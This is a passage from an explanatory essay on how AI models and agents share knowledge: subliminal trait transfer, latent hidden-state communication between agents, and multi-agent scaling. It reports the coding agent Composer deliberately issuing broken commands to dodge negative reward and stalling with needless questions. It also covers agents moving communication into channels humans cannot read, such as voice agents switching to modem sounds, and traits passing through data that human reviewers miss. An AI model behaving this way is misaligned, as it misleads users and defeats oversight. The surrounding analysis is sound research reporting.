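A simple example shows why a common origin could matter. Suppose a model's score for a certain number is twice one of its weights, and its score for "owl" is three times the same weight, which starts at 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises the weight to 1.2, so its number score rises from 2 to 2.4 and its owl score from 3 to 3.6. A student that starts with the same weight and learns to give the number a score of 2.4 also ends up with a weight of 1.2. Its owl score therefore rises to 3.6, even though its training data didn't mention owls. In an unrelated model, the owl score might depend on a different weight, which learning the numbers wouldn't change.

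Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ, and let the matrix J describe how sensitive the model's outputs on some input are to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step towards those outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of this direction and Δ is |JΔ|², which can't be negative. Imitation on any input therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to that direction.

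The same effect appeared in an experiment on digit recognition. A student network trained on images of pure noise to imitate a teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. It then read more than half of a set of real digits correctly, but only if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

The proof doesn't establish how strong the effect will be in a large language model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it is fragile. They used LoRA, the compact weight changes described earlier, to train students on number lists from the open model Qwen2.5. With a medium-sized LoRA, a teacher's preference for wolves raised the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. The effect was weaker with much smaller or larger LoRAs, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.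 Llama 3.1 didn't show it, even though teacher and student were the same model.

The effect also depended on the wording around the task. During training, each list came with a standard instruction that began by telling the model it was Qwen. Without this instruction in the test, the same student mentioned wolves in only 13 per cent of answers. Applying the LoRA only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. The student had apparently learned to favour wolves in the setting where it had trained on the numbers, rather than in general.

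The results are consistent if a common origin makes this kind of transfer possible but not reliable. Nief and colleagues consider it an unstable channel. It would also be a poor way to teach a skill such as surgery, because the sender can't easily control what the receiver learns. But the same numbers can convey something to a related model and almost nothing to an unrelated one, and people who check training data by reading it can miss what a related model will learn from it.

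### Copying a brain without merging it

A digital mind is easy to copy, but not necessarily easy to merge. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy run by *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains. He assumes engineers learn to scan and run brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. They could train one em as a surgeon and then make a thousand copies, each of which would have the full skill without spending five years in residency.

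After the copying, each copy would learn separately. Hanson expects ems to create short-lived copies, which he calls *spurs*, to do a few hours' work and then end or retire. A spur could report its results to the original, but the original wouldn't remember doing the work. Ems would have to share anything learned after the copying through speech and practice, though they could talk much faster than people if they ran on faster computers.

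Two new copies of one em would have matching connections, which two people never do. After the copies had an hour of separate experience, someone could in principle average the changes in those connections, but nobody knows whether the result would work. Brains grow and remove connections as well as adjusting them, and in The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton says researchers still don't know how a brain gets the information it needs to choose which connections to strengthen. Researchers train artificial networks using gradients they can calculate, but no one has an equivalent for an emulated brain. After a year apart, two ems might be as hard to average as the copies in the last row of the earlier table.

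Hanson's ems therefore show that two advantages Hinton describes together are separable. Any mind that runs as software can survive the loss of its hardware by restarting elsewhere. Sharing what each copy learns after it is made also depends on how the mind stores its knowledge and how long the copies have been apart.

### What AI products pool in practice

The thousands of copies of a chatbot that serve customers at any moment mostly don't learn from each other. Their weights stay fixed while they work, so there are no weight changes to average. Anything a copy learns in a conversation stays in that conversation's context or in saved notes, which other copies can use only by reading them. Companies train later models on some of their customers' conversations, but they do this centrally.

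Phone keyboards come much closer to Hinton's description. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google trained the model that suggests the next word in its Gboard app. Each phone briefly trained a copy on what its owner had typed and sent back only the weight changes, which a server averaged. About 1.5 million phones took part over four or five days. But the model had 1.4 million weights, less than a millionth as many as Kimi K3.

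The code editor Cursor has one of the fastest publicly described update cycles for a large model. In March 2026, Cursor explained that it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its programming agent, Composer, and turns the users' reactions into rewards, as Daily Dose of Data Science recounts. It then trains the model centrally and can release an improved version every five hours. For Tab, a model that suggests code as people type, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

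This pools the experience of running copies, but not in the way Hinton describes. The copies send back records of what they did, a single training process uses those records to work out the weight changes, and the updated model is then copied. The gains per round are modest. Users kept about 2.3 per cent more of Composer's edits, and their dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3.1 per cent, according to a summary on daily.dev.

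The same summary describes two bad habits that Composer learned from its users. It sometimes issued broken commands on purpose to avoid a negative reward, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Habits like these reach every user with the next version, just as improvements do.

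## Do AI agents gain by exchanging internal states instead of text?

AI agents that work on a task together usually send each other text. For example, one model writes a plan that another uses to solve the problem. In latent communication, the sender passes on its hidden states directly, without turning them into tokens one at a time, and the receiver doesn't have to turn tokens back into hidden states.

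### What a token leaves out

The usual argument for latent communication is that a hidden state can hold many more bits than a token. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, about 4,000 times the 15 to 17 bits a token can carry. Liu gives a lower figure of over 40,000 bits, still more than 2,000 times a token's capacity. Picking one token also discards the alternatives. If a model is almost evenly split between "6" and "9", the receiver sees only the digit the model picked.

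But 65,536 bits is the storage size, and the usable information may be far smaller. A kitchen scale that displays ten decimal places tells the cook no more about the flour than one that is accurate to the gram. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate that sending hidden states can be 377 times as efficient as text for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their figure matches a count in which each of 4,096 numbers has only three distinguishable values and a token carries 17.2 bits:

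4,096 × log₂3 ÷ 17.2 ≈ 377

The ratio would be 238 if a model could distinguish only two values per number, and about 3,800 if it could use the full 16 bits. The advantage therefore depends on how many values a model can distinguish, and the calculation uses an assumed figure for this, not a measured one.

The data-processing inequality sets another limit. A model computes its hidden states from the text it has read, so after a 50-token question those states can hold at most 850 bits about the question, however much memory they take up. A receiver with the same weights that has read the same question could compute the states itself, so sending them would only save computation.

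Researchers have also tested how much text a single list of numbers can hold. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a model given one such list as input could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. But *Progressive Cramming* (2026) suggests that such a list can steer the model to the right output in a brittle way, without holding information the model can use flexibly. Similarly, a singer may be able to perform a song in a language they don't speak without being able to answer questions about the lyrics.

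A text message can also be longer than one token. A hundred tokens can carry up to 1,700 bits, and a sender unsure whether a digit is 6 or 9 can say so in a sentence. So the difference in bits shows that text may need more steps to convey the same content, but it doesn't show that text can't convey it.

### Averaging over possible words

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, introduced an early method called CIPHER. A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that enters its first layer. CIPHER sends the average of the embeddings of all the tokens the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the embedding for "6" is (1, 0) and has a probability of 40 per cent, while the embedding for "9" is (0, 1) and has a probability of 60 per cent. If the model writes "9", the receiver gets (0, 1). With CIPHER, it gets (0.4,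 0.6), which includes the sender's uncertainty. The sender also uses this average as its own next input, then repeats the process.

Pham and colleagues tested CIPHER in debates where two models answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. Two copies of LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, got 85.0 per cent of arithmetic problems right with CIPHER and 81.1 per cent with text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got 66.0 per cent with CIPHER and 64.8 per cent with text, a difference of only two or three questions out of 200. Across all the models and tasks, CIPHER scored between 0.5 and 5 percentage points higher than text.

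Using the averages only where the sender's uncertainty about the next token was high kept nearly all of the gain on arithmetic. Using them only where it was low made the results much worse. This is fairly good evidence that text can lose useful information about uncertainty. CIPHER needs models with the same vocabulary, but their embeddings can differ, because a program can apply the sender's probabilities to the receiver's embedding table.

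### Hidden states and caches

A hidden state from a middle layer contains more of the sender's intermediate computation than an embedding does. In *J-Comm*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention a method by Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li that replaces the receiver's hidden state with the sender's, or adds or averages the two. The receiver's remaining layers then process the result.

Zou and colleagues' method, LatentMAS, passes on the whole KV cache. In its simplest form, four copies of one model work in a chain:

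1. The first copy reads the question and its instructions, for example to act as a planner.
2. It doesn't write anything. It converts its final hidden state into something like an embedding, uses that as its next input, and repeats this, usually 40 to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the results latent thoughts.
3. A program places the copy's KV cache, which covers the question, the instructions and the latent thoughts, in front of the next copy's own cache.
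4. The next copy does the same, and only the last one writes an answer.

The cache needs no translation because every agent runs the same model. Zou and colleagues prove that the transfer is lossless, meaning the receiver gives the same output as if it had processed the sender's material itself.

"Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems" reports that LatentMAS was 2.8 per cent more accurate than a similar chain of agents using text, averaged over nine benchmarks, and about four times as fast. The gain in accuracy is uneven. It averages about 1.5 percentage points across the paper's 24 comparisons for Qwen3 models in a chain, and text did at least as well in six. The gain in speed is much clearer, although a single model was usually faster than either team, but less accurate.

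### Connecting different models

Two different models can't use each other's caches directly, but separately trained models have enough in common for some translation to work. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate between the caches of two models. Both models read the same question. The network combines their caches to calculate a correction and adds it to the receiving model's cache at the layers where this helped during training. Both models' weights stay fixed.

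With this link, receivers were about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent more accurate than with a written analysis from the sender, and about 2.5 times as fast. But the network was trained on 500,000 examples, while the pairs using text had no comparable training, so some of the gain might come from the training rather than from what the sender contributed.

Wang and colleagues' J-Comm uses tokens as a common code between models. It sends two kinds of information about each of the last 400 steps of the sender's reasoning. One is a weighted average like CIPHER's, built from the receiver's embeddings. The other describes the sender's hidden state at a middle layer, using 32 tokens and a score for each.

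These scores depend on an earlier calibration, which finds a direction in the hidden state for each token. Moving the hidden state in that direction makes the model more likely to use the token later. A high score for "rotation" means the sender's hidden state points strongly in the direction for "rotation". The receiver looks up its own directions for the same 32 tokens, combines them using the scores, and adds the result to its hidden state. The two models' hidden states can therefore have different lengths.

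Qwen3-4B scored 1.3 to 8.6 percentage points higher on all seven benchmarks when the larger Qwen3-8B communicated with it through J-Comm instead of a written plan. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B got 40 per cent right alone, 46 per cent with a written plan and 55 per cent with J-Comm.

The comparison probably favours J-Comm, though. Its sender could take up to 32,768 steps, while the sender using text was limited to between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, depending on the benchmark. The written plan was also supposed to leave out the final answer, but the last 400 steps of the J-Comm sender's reasoning may well contain it.

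Wang and colleagues also tested the older methods with two copies of Qwen3-4B. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, LatentMAS scored 83.2 per cent and CIPHER 80.4, while Qwen3-4B alone had scored 88.2 in the main experiment. Both methods also scored below the solo model on the other two benchmarks in this comparison, so adding a channel with more capacity can apparently make a receiver perform worse.

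### Messages about the wrong question

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that the receiver used what the sender had worked out, because an extra cache could help in other ways. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing the messages in LatentMAS. They compared four settings:

- no message
- the sender's message about a different question from the same benchmark
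- a message about the current question that the receiver generated itself, with the same amount of computation
- the sender's message about the current question

The total effect of the real message is then the effect of a message about the wrong question plus whatever the right question adds. All the effects in this table are in percentage points:

| Benchmark and model | Questions | Total effect | Effect with the wrong question | Added by the right question |
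|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On MATH-500, the message helped Qwen3-4B answer nine more of 60 questions. On average, the model would still have answered five of those nine if the sender had been working on a different problem.

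Zhang and Emu list extra computation and reused context among the possible reasons for such gains. A cache about another maths problem might also serve as a worked example. Fu and colleagues found a similar effect within a single model, where putting worked examples before a question raised accuracy from 58.4 to 63.4 per cent. Accuracy was still 62.3 per cent when they deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered, so the examples had helped mostly by changing how the model represented the question.

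The samples are small, so the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50, and the interval for the 1.88 points includes zero. It is also unclear how much a separate sender helps. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the receiver scored 10 points higher using the sender's message than using one it made itself, but with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K it scored 2 points lower, a difference that could be chance.

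Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger test of LatentMAS, with 500 questions per benchmark and five repetitions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B got 93.68 per cent right whether it received the correct cache or one about another question. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the advantage of the correct cache was reliably below 2.8 points, the figure they used for LatentMAS's reported gain over text. Only one combination had a detectable advantage, of about 1.5 points.

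Having a normal cache still mattered. On a set of medical exam questions, replacing every number in the cache with zero lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, while using a cache about another question lowered it by 0.4. Comparing the real cache only with the zeroed one would have made the message look very informative.

These results are less surprising because both agents had the same weights and were given the same question, so the receiver could have computed anything the sender had computed.

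### When the receiver needs the sender's facts

Cheng and colleagues also designed a test that the receiver could not pass without a message. The sender saw four invented facts, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up word, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver saw one of the words and had to pick the matching name from the four. They tried this with LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, a method that sends only some layers of the cache. Qwen3-8B was the receiver each time:

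| Method | Right message | Message with other facts | Facts given to the receiver as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm, sending 11 of 36 layers | 32% | 23% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 99.8% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With LatentMAS, the receiver did worse than that when given the wrong message, because it used the message and almost two-thirds of the time picked the answer that the wrong facts implied. Cache-to-Cache transferred no detectable facts, but this was a hard test for it because its designers had trained it for two models that read the same text. Its gains on ordinary benchmarks may have another cause, though this result doesn't prove that they do.

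Text did as well as the best latent method here. The setup somewhat favored text, because the researchers put the facts directly into the receiver's prompt, so the sender didn't have to decide what to write. But four short facts would easily fit in a message.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) reported similarly large effects with a different kind of model. A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks and revises the whole answer over several passes, whereas most language models write from left to right. In the paper's method, a trained network compresses the sender's hidden states into four lists of 128 numbers, and another network feeds these into the receiver while both agents are still revising.

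The researchers gave two agents three tasks and split the necessary information between them. In the first, each agent had part of a chain of two to four facts, such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". In the second, one agent knew which of ten slots it needed and the other had the table of codes. The third used multiple-choice science questions from the QASC benchmark, and each agent received one of two supporting facts.

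| Task | No message | Right message | Wrong message | One late exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | not tested |
| Slot and code table | 9.8% | 100% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

When the researchers changed one of the sender's facts in the chain task, the receiver gave the new answer in 72.9 per cent of cases, so it was clearly using the content of the message.

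The timing of the exchanges also mattered. The agent with the code table couldn't choose a code until it received the slot number, so a single exchange at the end came too late. In the science task, each agent could process its own fact first, and one exchange just before the answer worked better than four spread throughout.

These results probably differ from Zhang and Emu's mostly because of which agents had the information. On MATH-500, both agents had the whole problem, so a message could save the receiver work or prompt it to reason differently, but it couldn't supply a missing fact. In the chain task, the receiver needed the sender's fact, and a message about another example helped it hardly more than no message at all. Cheng and colleagues saw the same difference when they used LatentMAS for both kinds of task.

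LatentMAS needs no extra training, while Gazzaev and colleagues trained a separate link for each task. Their first attempts to reuse a link on a different kind of task produced no detectable benefit. They also didn't compare their links with text. At 16 bits per number, each message is 8,192 bits, but asking for one of ten slots requires only 3.3 bits, which fit in a single token.

### Smaller caches can work as well

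KV caches take up much more space than text. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token in each layer, its cache takes about 1.2 million bits per token. Sending the cache for 1,000 tokens would take 12 milliseconds over a link of 100 billion bits per second, but 1.2 seconds over a home connection of 1 billion bits per second. Bandwidth can therefore be a tight limit on latent communication where it wouldn't be for text.

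Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, reduced the amount of data that agents send in LatentMAS. Each agent sends all of its latent thoughts but only 9.9 to 20.2 per cent of the cache for its prompt, keeping the prompt tokens it drew on most while producing those thoughts. The method then restores some of the information from the dropped tokens. Suppose the kept values all point along (1, 0) and a dropped value is (3, 2). The receiver can recover something like (3, 0) from the kept values, so only (0, 2) is missing. The method combines these missing parts from all the dropped tokens and adds a scaled version to each kept value.

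This cut the traffic by a factor of 4.7. On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed close to its accuracy with the full cache, and was higher on several. Most of the prompt's cache was apparently unnecessary, perhaps because the receiver already has the question.

### Is text the limit for today's agents?

Text limits how fast agents can work together. Fu and colleagues timed two small models on general-knowledge questions. With text, an answer took 1,596 milliseconds on average, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing about 80 tokens. The receiver took only 32 milliseconds to read its prompt of about 332 tokens. Cache-to-Cache, which passes on the sender's internal cache instead of text, cut the total to 445 milliseconds, including 90 to convert the cache.

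At 17 bits per token, the sender produced at most about 1,000 bits per second. That is 100 times the human rate that Zheng and Meister estimated, but only a millionth of what a home connection could carry. The delay comes from writing tokens one at a time, so a faster connection would hardly help, but a model that wrote faster would reduce the advantage of sending caches.

Text doesn't appear to limit accuracy much in most of these experiments. When both agents had the same question, the content of the latent message usually added little. When the receiver needed facts from elsewhere, it could use them just as well in text. CIPHER's gains when the sender was uncertain are the best evidence that text loses something useful, but they were small and came from models now three years old.

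J-Comm's advantage over text also shrank when Qwen3-8B sent messages to Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family. Llama answered 40 of 198 science questions correctly on its own, 73 with a written plan and 75 with J-Comm. It still got 69 right when J-Comm's token scores came from a different question.

Without text, people can't read what the agents tell each other, which makes mistakes and misbehaviour harder to catch. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents confirmed that they were both AIs, then switched from English to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. J-Comm's messages are partly readable because they include tokens. One message about a medical question had a high score for "apoptosis", a form of cell death, at 68 of its 400 positions, although the word wasn't in the question or the possible answers.

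Text could be a tighter limit in settings these experiments didn't cover. The models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and nearly all the tasks had short answers that are easy to put into words. Latent communication might help more with content that is hard to describe, such as the exact position of an object in a picture or the feel of a suture. To test this, researchers would need to give one agent that kind of information and compare how well a second agent does when it can ask questions in text, when it receives a latent message with the right content, and when it receives one with the wrong content.

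## Is more communication always better?

AI agents can gain a lot from each other even when they exchange only text. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave teams of identical agents a shared directory where they could post results, failed attempts and files. No agent had a special role or took charge. The researchers compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working alone, and every agent had the same budget.

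One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules, the goal and what each control does, then get through six to ten levels. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost never finishes a game by itself. (Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra find the games easy.)

| Number of agents | Team's success rate | Success rate for the best of the same number alone | Independent agents needed to match the team |
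|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

Three communicating agents therefore did as well as about four times as many independent ones, and five did as well as more than six times as many. But the gains were concentrated in a few games, and teams of five finished only four of the 25. On one of these, LP85, all 64 solo attempts failed, but teams of five succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Teams got less far than independent agents on seven games, but the average difference was always less than one level.

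In another test, agents wrote programs to pack shapes like Tetris pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was slow. A second agent wrote a fast version from that description alone. A third extended the method to also count contact with the walls of the box. Their program scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the previous record.

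The idea that made the difference fits in about one sentence, or roughly 100 bits at one bit per character. That was enough because the receiver was a copy of the same model and already understood the problem.

A team also did better than independent agents on a task that lasted four days. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked together to write the smallest program that could read handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. Their program took 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best independent agent. One agent had pursued a design that fell behind the others, then combined it with a teammate's design. The combined program set a new record, and the teammate then cut two more bytes from it.

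### What a team needs in order to gain

Suppose a task has two stages, and two agents differ in how long they take to solve each:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, alone | 2 hours | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| Agent B, alone | 8 hours | 3 hours | 11 hours |
| A and B, sharing progress | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |

Independent agents finish when one of them has completed every stage. A team moves on as soon as anyone completes the current stage. If X is the time that agent i takes over stage j, the two finishing times are:

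T(alone) = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

In this model, the team is never slower, and its advantage tends to grow with the number of stages. If the task has only one stage, the formulas are identical and sharing gains nothing. Park and colleagues use the model as an illustration. It assumes that agents can recognise progress and can hand it over without spending any time or effort.

Communication has drawbacks for real agents. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents were ahead of the communicating team until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens. When the researchers gave five agents a fifth of the usual number of moves each, the team did worse than one agent with the full number in both games tested. On the digit task, the team trailed for about the first hour.

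Agents also need a way to check their progress. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks in which agents type commands into a computer, and the grader runs only after they finish. One agent alone solved 52.53 per cent of the tasks, and pairs of communicating agents solved 60.67 per cent. Pairs of independent agents solved 62.36 per cent, but they could submit two answers and needed only one to be right, while the communicating pairs submitted one. The difference between the pairs is also only one or two tasks, from a handful of trials. Still, this is a much worse result for communication than the others, and a plausible reason is that the agents had no reliable score while they worked.

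### When teams gain little

Earlier teams often performed poorly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records from seven open-source systems that failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. About a third of the failures they classified arose between agents. For example, an agent told to log in with an email address found in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number. It used the email address anyway and never told the agent that had instructed it. A faster link would not have helped, because the agent sent no message about the problem.

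Yubin Kim and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents under controlled conditions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026) that teams did about 81 per cent better on some tasks and 70 per cent worse on others. Tasks that split into separate parts benefited most. Teams were much less likely to help once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. Too little communication was also harmful, since errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently but only 4.4 times in those with a central checker.

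Communication also takes tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a team usually uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. The team uses the extra tokens to give each agent the same background, write messages and summarise work for the next agent.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord that makes this cost look more worthwhile. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent for the same result. Each member therefore used half as many as the single agent would have, and the team could finish in half the time. Ord estimates that multiplying the number of agents by 10 is worth as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens:

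equivalent tokens for one agent = (number of agents)^λ, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7

Park and colleagues found cases where a team can do what one agent can't, however long it works. On LP85, a single agent with five times the usual number of moves never got above 10 per cent, while the team reached 65 per cent. But they chose LP85 for this test because communication had already helped there.

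Counting finished work can also make communication look more efficient than it is. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the research. The agents sharing a forum therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of their 266 flaws were in code that the independent agents were not told to search. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so communication seems to have changed where agents looked more than how efficiently they found flaws.

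### A million agents

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam expects steep diminishing returns from adding AI agents. He argues that more agents mostly add speed, and that their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. He notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If this followed a simple power law, doubling the tokens would add only about 7 per cent more experiments.

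This ratio is weak evidence about communication, because experiments also need chips and time, and researchers use tokens for much besides experiments. By Ord's formula, a million agents would accomplish as much as a single agent given about 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens. That would be a very small gain for a million agents, but still a lot of extra work. The calculation extrapolates from much smaller teams, so it could be far off in either direction.

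*Agensh* (2026), which describes software for coordinating up to 1,024 agents, measures this more directly, and its results mostly support Naam. On five of the hardest tasks in a programming benchmark, going from one agent to 128 raised the average share of tests passed from 19.31 to 28.78 per cent, or about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the team.

However, Park and colleagues mention that about 10,000 agents working at the same time produced OpenAI's major result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also mention that an exchange between two agents produced the key idea for an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. These examples count against a strong version of Naam's claim, but they don't show how much communication contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same number of agents working separately.

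The optimistic case relies less on the number of agents than on how they are organised. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, argues that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents with abilities beyond those of any one model. Its precedent is evolution, in which single cells formed bodies and people formed cultures. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes the essay's view that a network's intelligence will lie in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", meaning the software and institutions that organise the agents. If so, a well-organised group could outperform a nominally smarter single model.

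The evolutionary comparison gives no estimate of how large the gains would be. But Naam and Bratton could both be right, because Naam mostly discusses adding more agents, while the essay is about arranging them better. The disagreement then depends partly on how quickly agents learn to organise themselves. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that teams built from elaborate prompts would not last. Mollick, who teaches management, has moved in the same direction. He had expected people to need time to work out how agents should divide their work, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he says he now thinks AI can learn this too.

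Agents serving different people still had problems in late 2026. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on everyday jobs such as ordering food for a group. In all four settings, the group got a worse outcome when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did. The agents had a way to communicate and the information was available, but some acted without using either.

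### Whether a narrow channel is useful

Slow communication may have benefits. Griffiths argues that human minds must solve problems with limited time, computation and communication, and that many distinctive features of human intelligence follow from these limits. People have short lives, so they must learn from few examples. They can't consider every possibility, so they break problems into parts. And they can't copy their knowledge into one another's brains, so they depend on *cumulative culture*, in which each generation learns some of what the last one knew and adds to it.

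Human limits explain why people think and teach as they do, but a mind without those limits wouldn't necessarily benefit from adopting them. People invented writing partly because memory is unreliable, but a more reliable memory would still be an advantage. To show that a narrow channel helps, researchers need to compare it with a wider one.

Experiments on *iterated learning* come close to this. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught people an invented language for 27 moving pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first person learned random words for about half of the pictures, then had to name all 27. The next person learned from those answers, and so on through ten people.

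The languages became much easier to learn, at first by losing words. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally ended up with the same name. In a second experiment, the researchers removed duplicate names before passing a language on. Words then developed parts that stood for colour, shape and movement, such as an ending "-ki" for horizontal movement. A learner needed only nine parts instead of 27 words and could name a picture they had never seen. Nobody designed this structure. Learners who hadn't seen a picture's name could still work it out if it followed a pattern, but a random name would probably be lost.

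The narrow channel therefore helped to create structure, but only together with pressure to keep meanings distinct. A narrow channel may not be necessary, however. Limor Raviv, Antje Meyer and Shiri Lev-Ari reported in 2019 that structured languages could develop within a single group, with no new generations, when members kept changing partners and had a growing number of pictures to describe.

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues had pairs of neural networks invent their own codes. Codes with more word-like parts were no better at describing new combinations, but new networks learned them more easily. If this holds more widely, structured language mainly helps new learners. Copies of a model that receive all their knowledge as weights would benefit less from it, although they would still need a language to communicate with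 people and other models.

The genome is another narrow channel between generations. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or about 6 billion bits in total. Suppose a human brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Identifying the neuron each connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome contains. *A critique of pure learning* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome can't list the connections, so it has to encode rules for growing them.

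Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Alexei Koulakov and Zador later imitated this in artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), they used a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. Given a short label for each of two neurons, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them. The larger network could then recognise most handwritten digits before any training of its own, although the small network had hundreds of times fewer weights. On harder problems, though not on simple ones, the generated networks also learned new tasks faster than usual, apparently because the compressed rules had kept what the tasks had in common.

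This is the best evidence here that compressing knowledge into a small code can improve it. But the benefit comes from the compression, which doesn't require slow links. An engineer can compress a model, test the result and keep the original, while an animal can't pass on its full set of connections as a backup.

A narrow channel inside a single network can also help. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Anirudh Goyal and colleagues built networks from specialised modules that competed to write to a small shared memory, which all of them could then read. On tasks such as deciding whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle, this often worked better than linking every pair of modules directly. Goyal and colleagues argue that competition for space encourages modules to specialise and keeps them coordinated.

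These were small networks, and the result doesn't hold for every system. Transformers, for example, work well even though each token can draw on every earlier one. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to play together in the video game StarCraft II while a program compressed their messages. More compression saved data but made the agents perform worse, although they could still learn the tasks.

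### How agents can share too much

Suppose each of five agents has a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the group will be right only 70 per cent of the time, even though all five agree.

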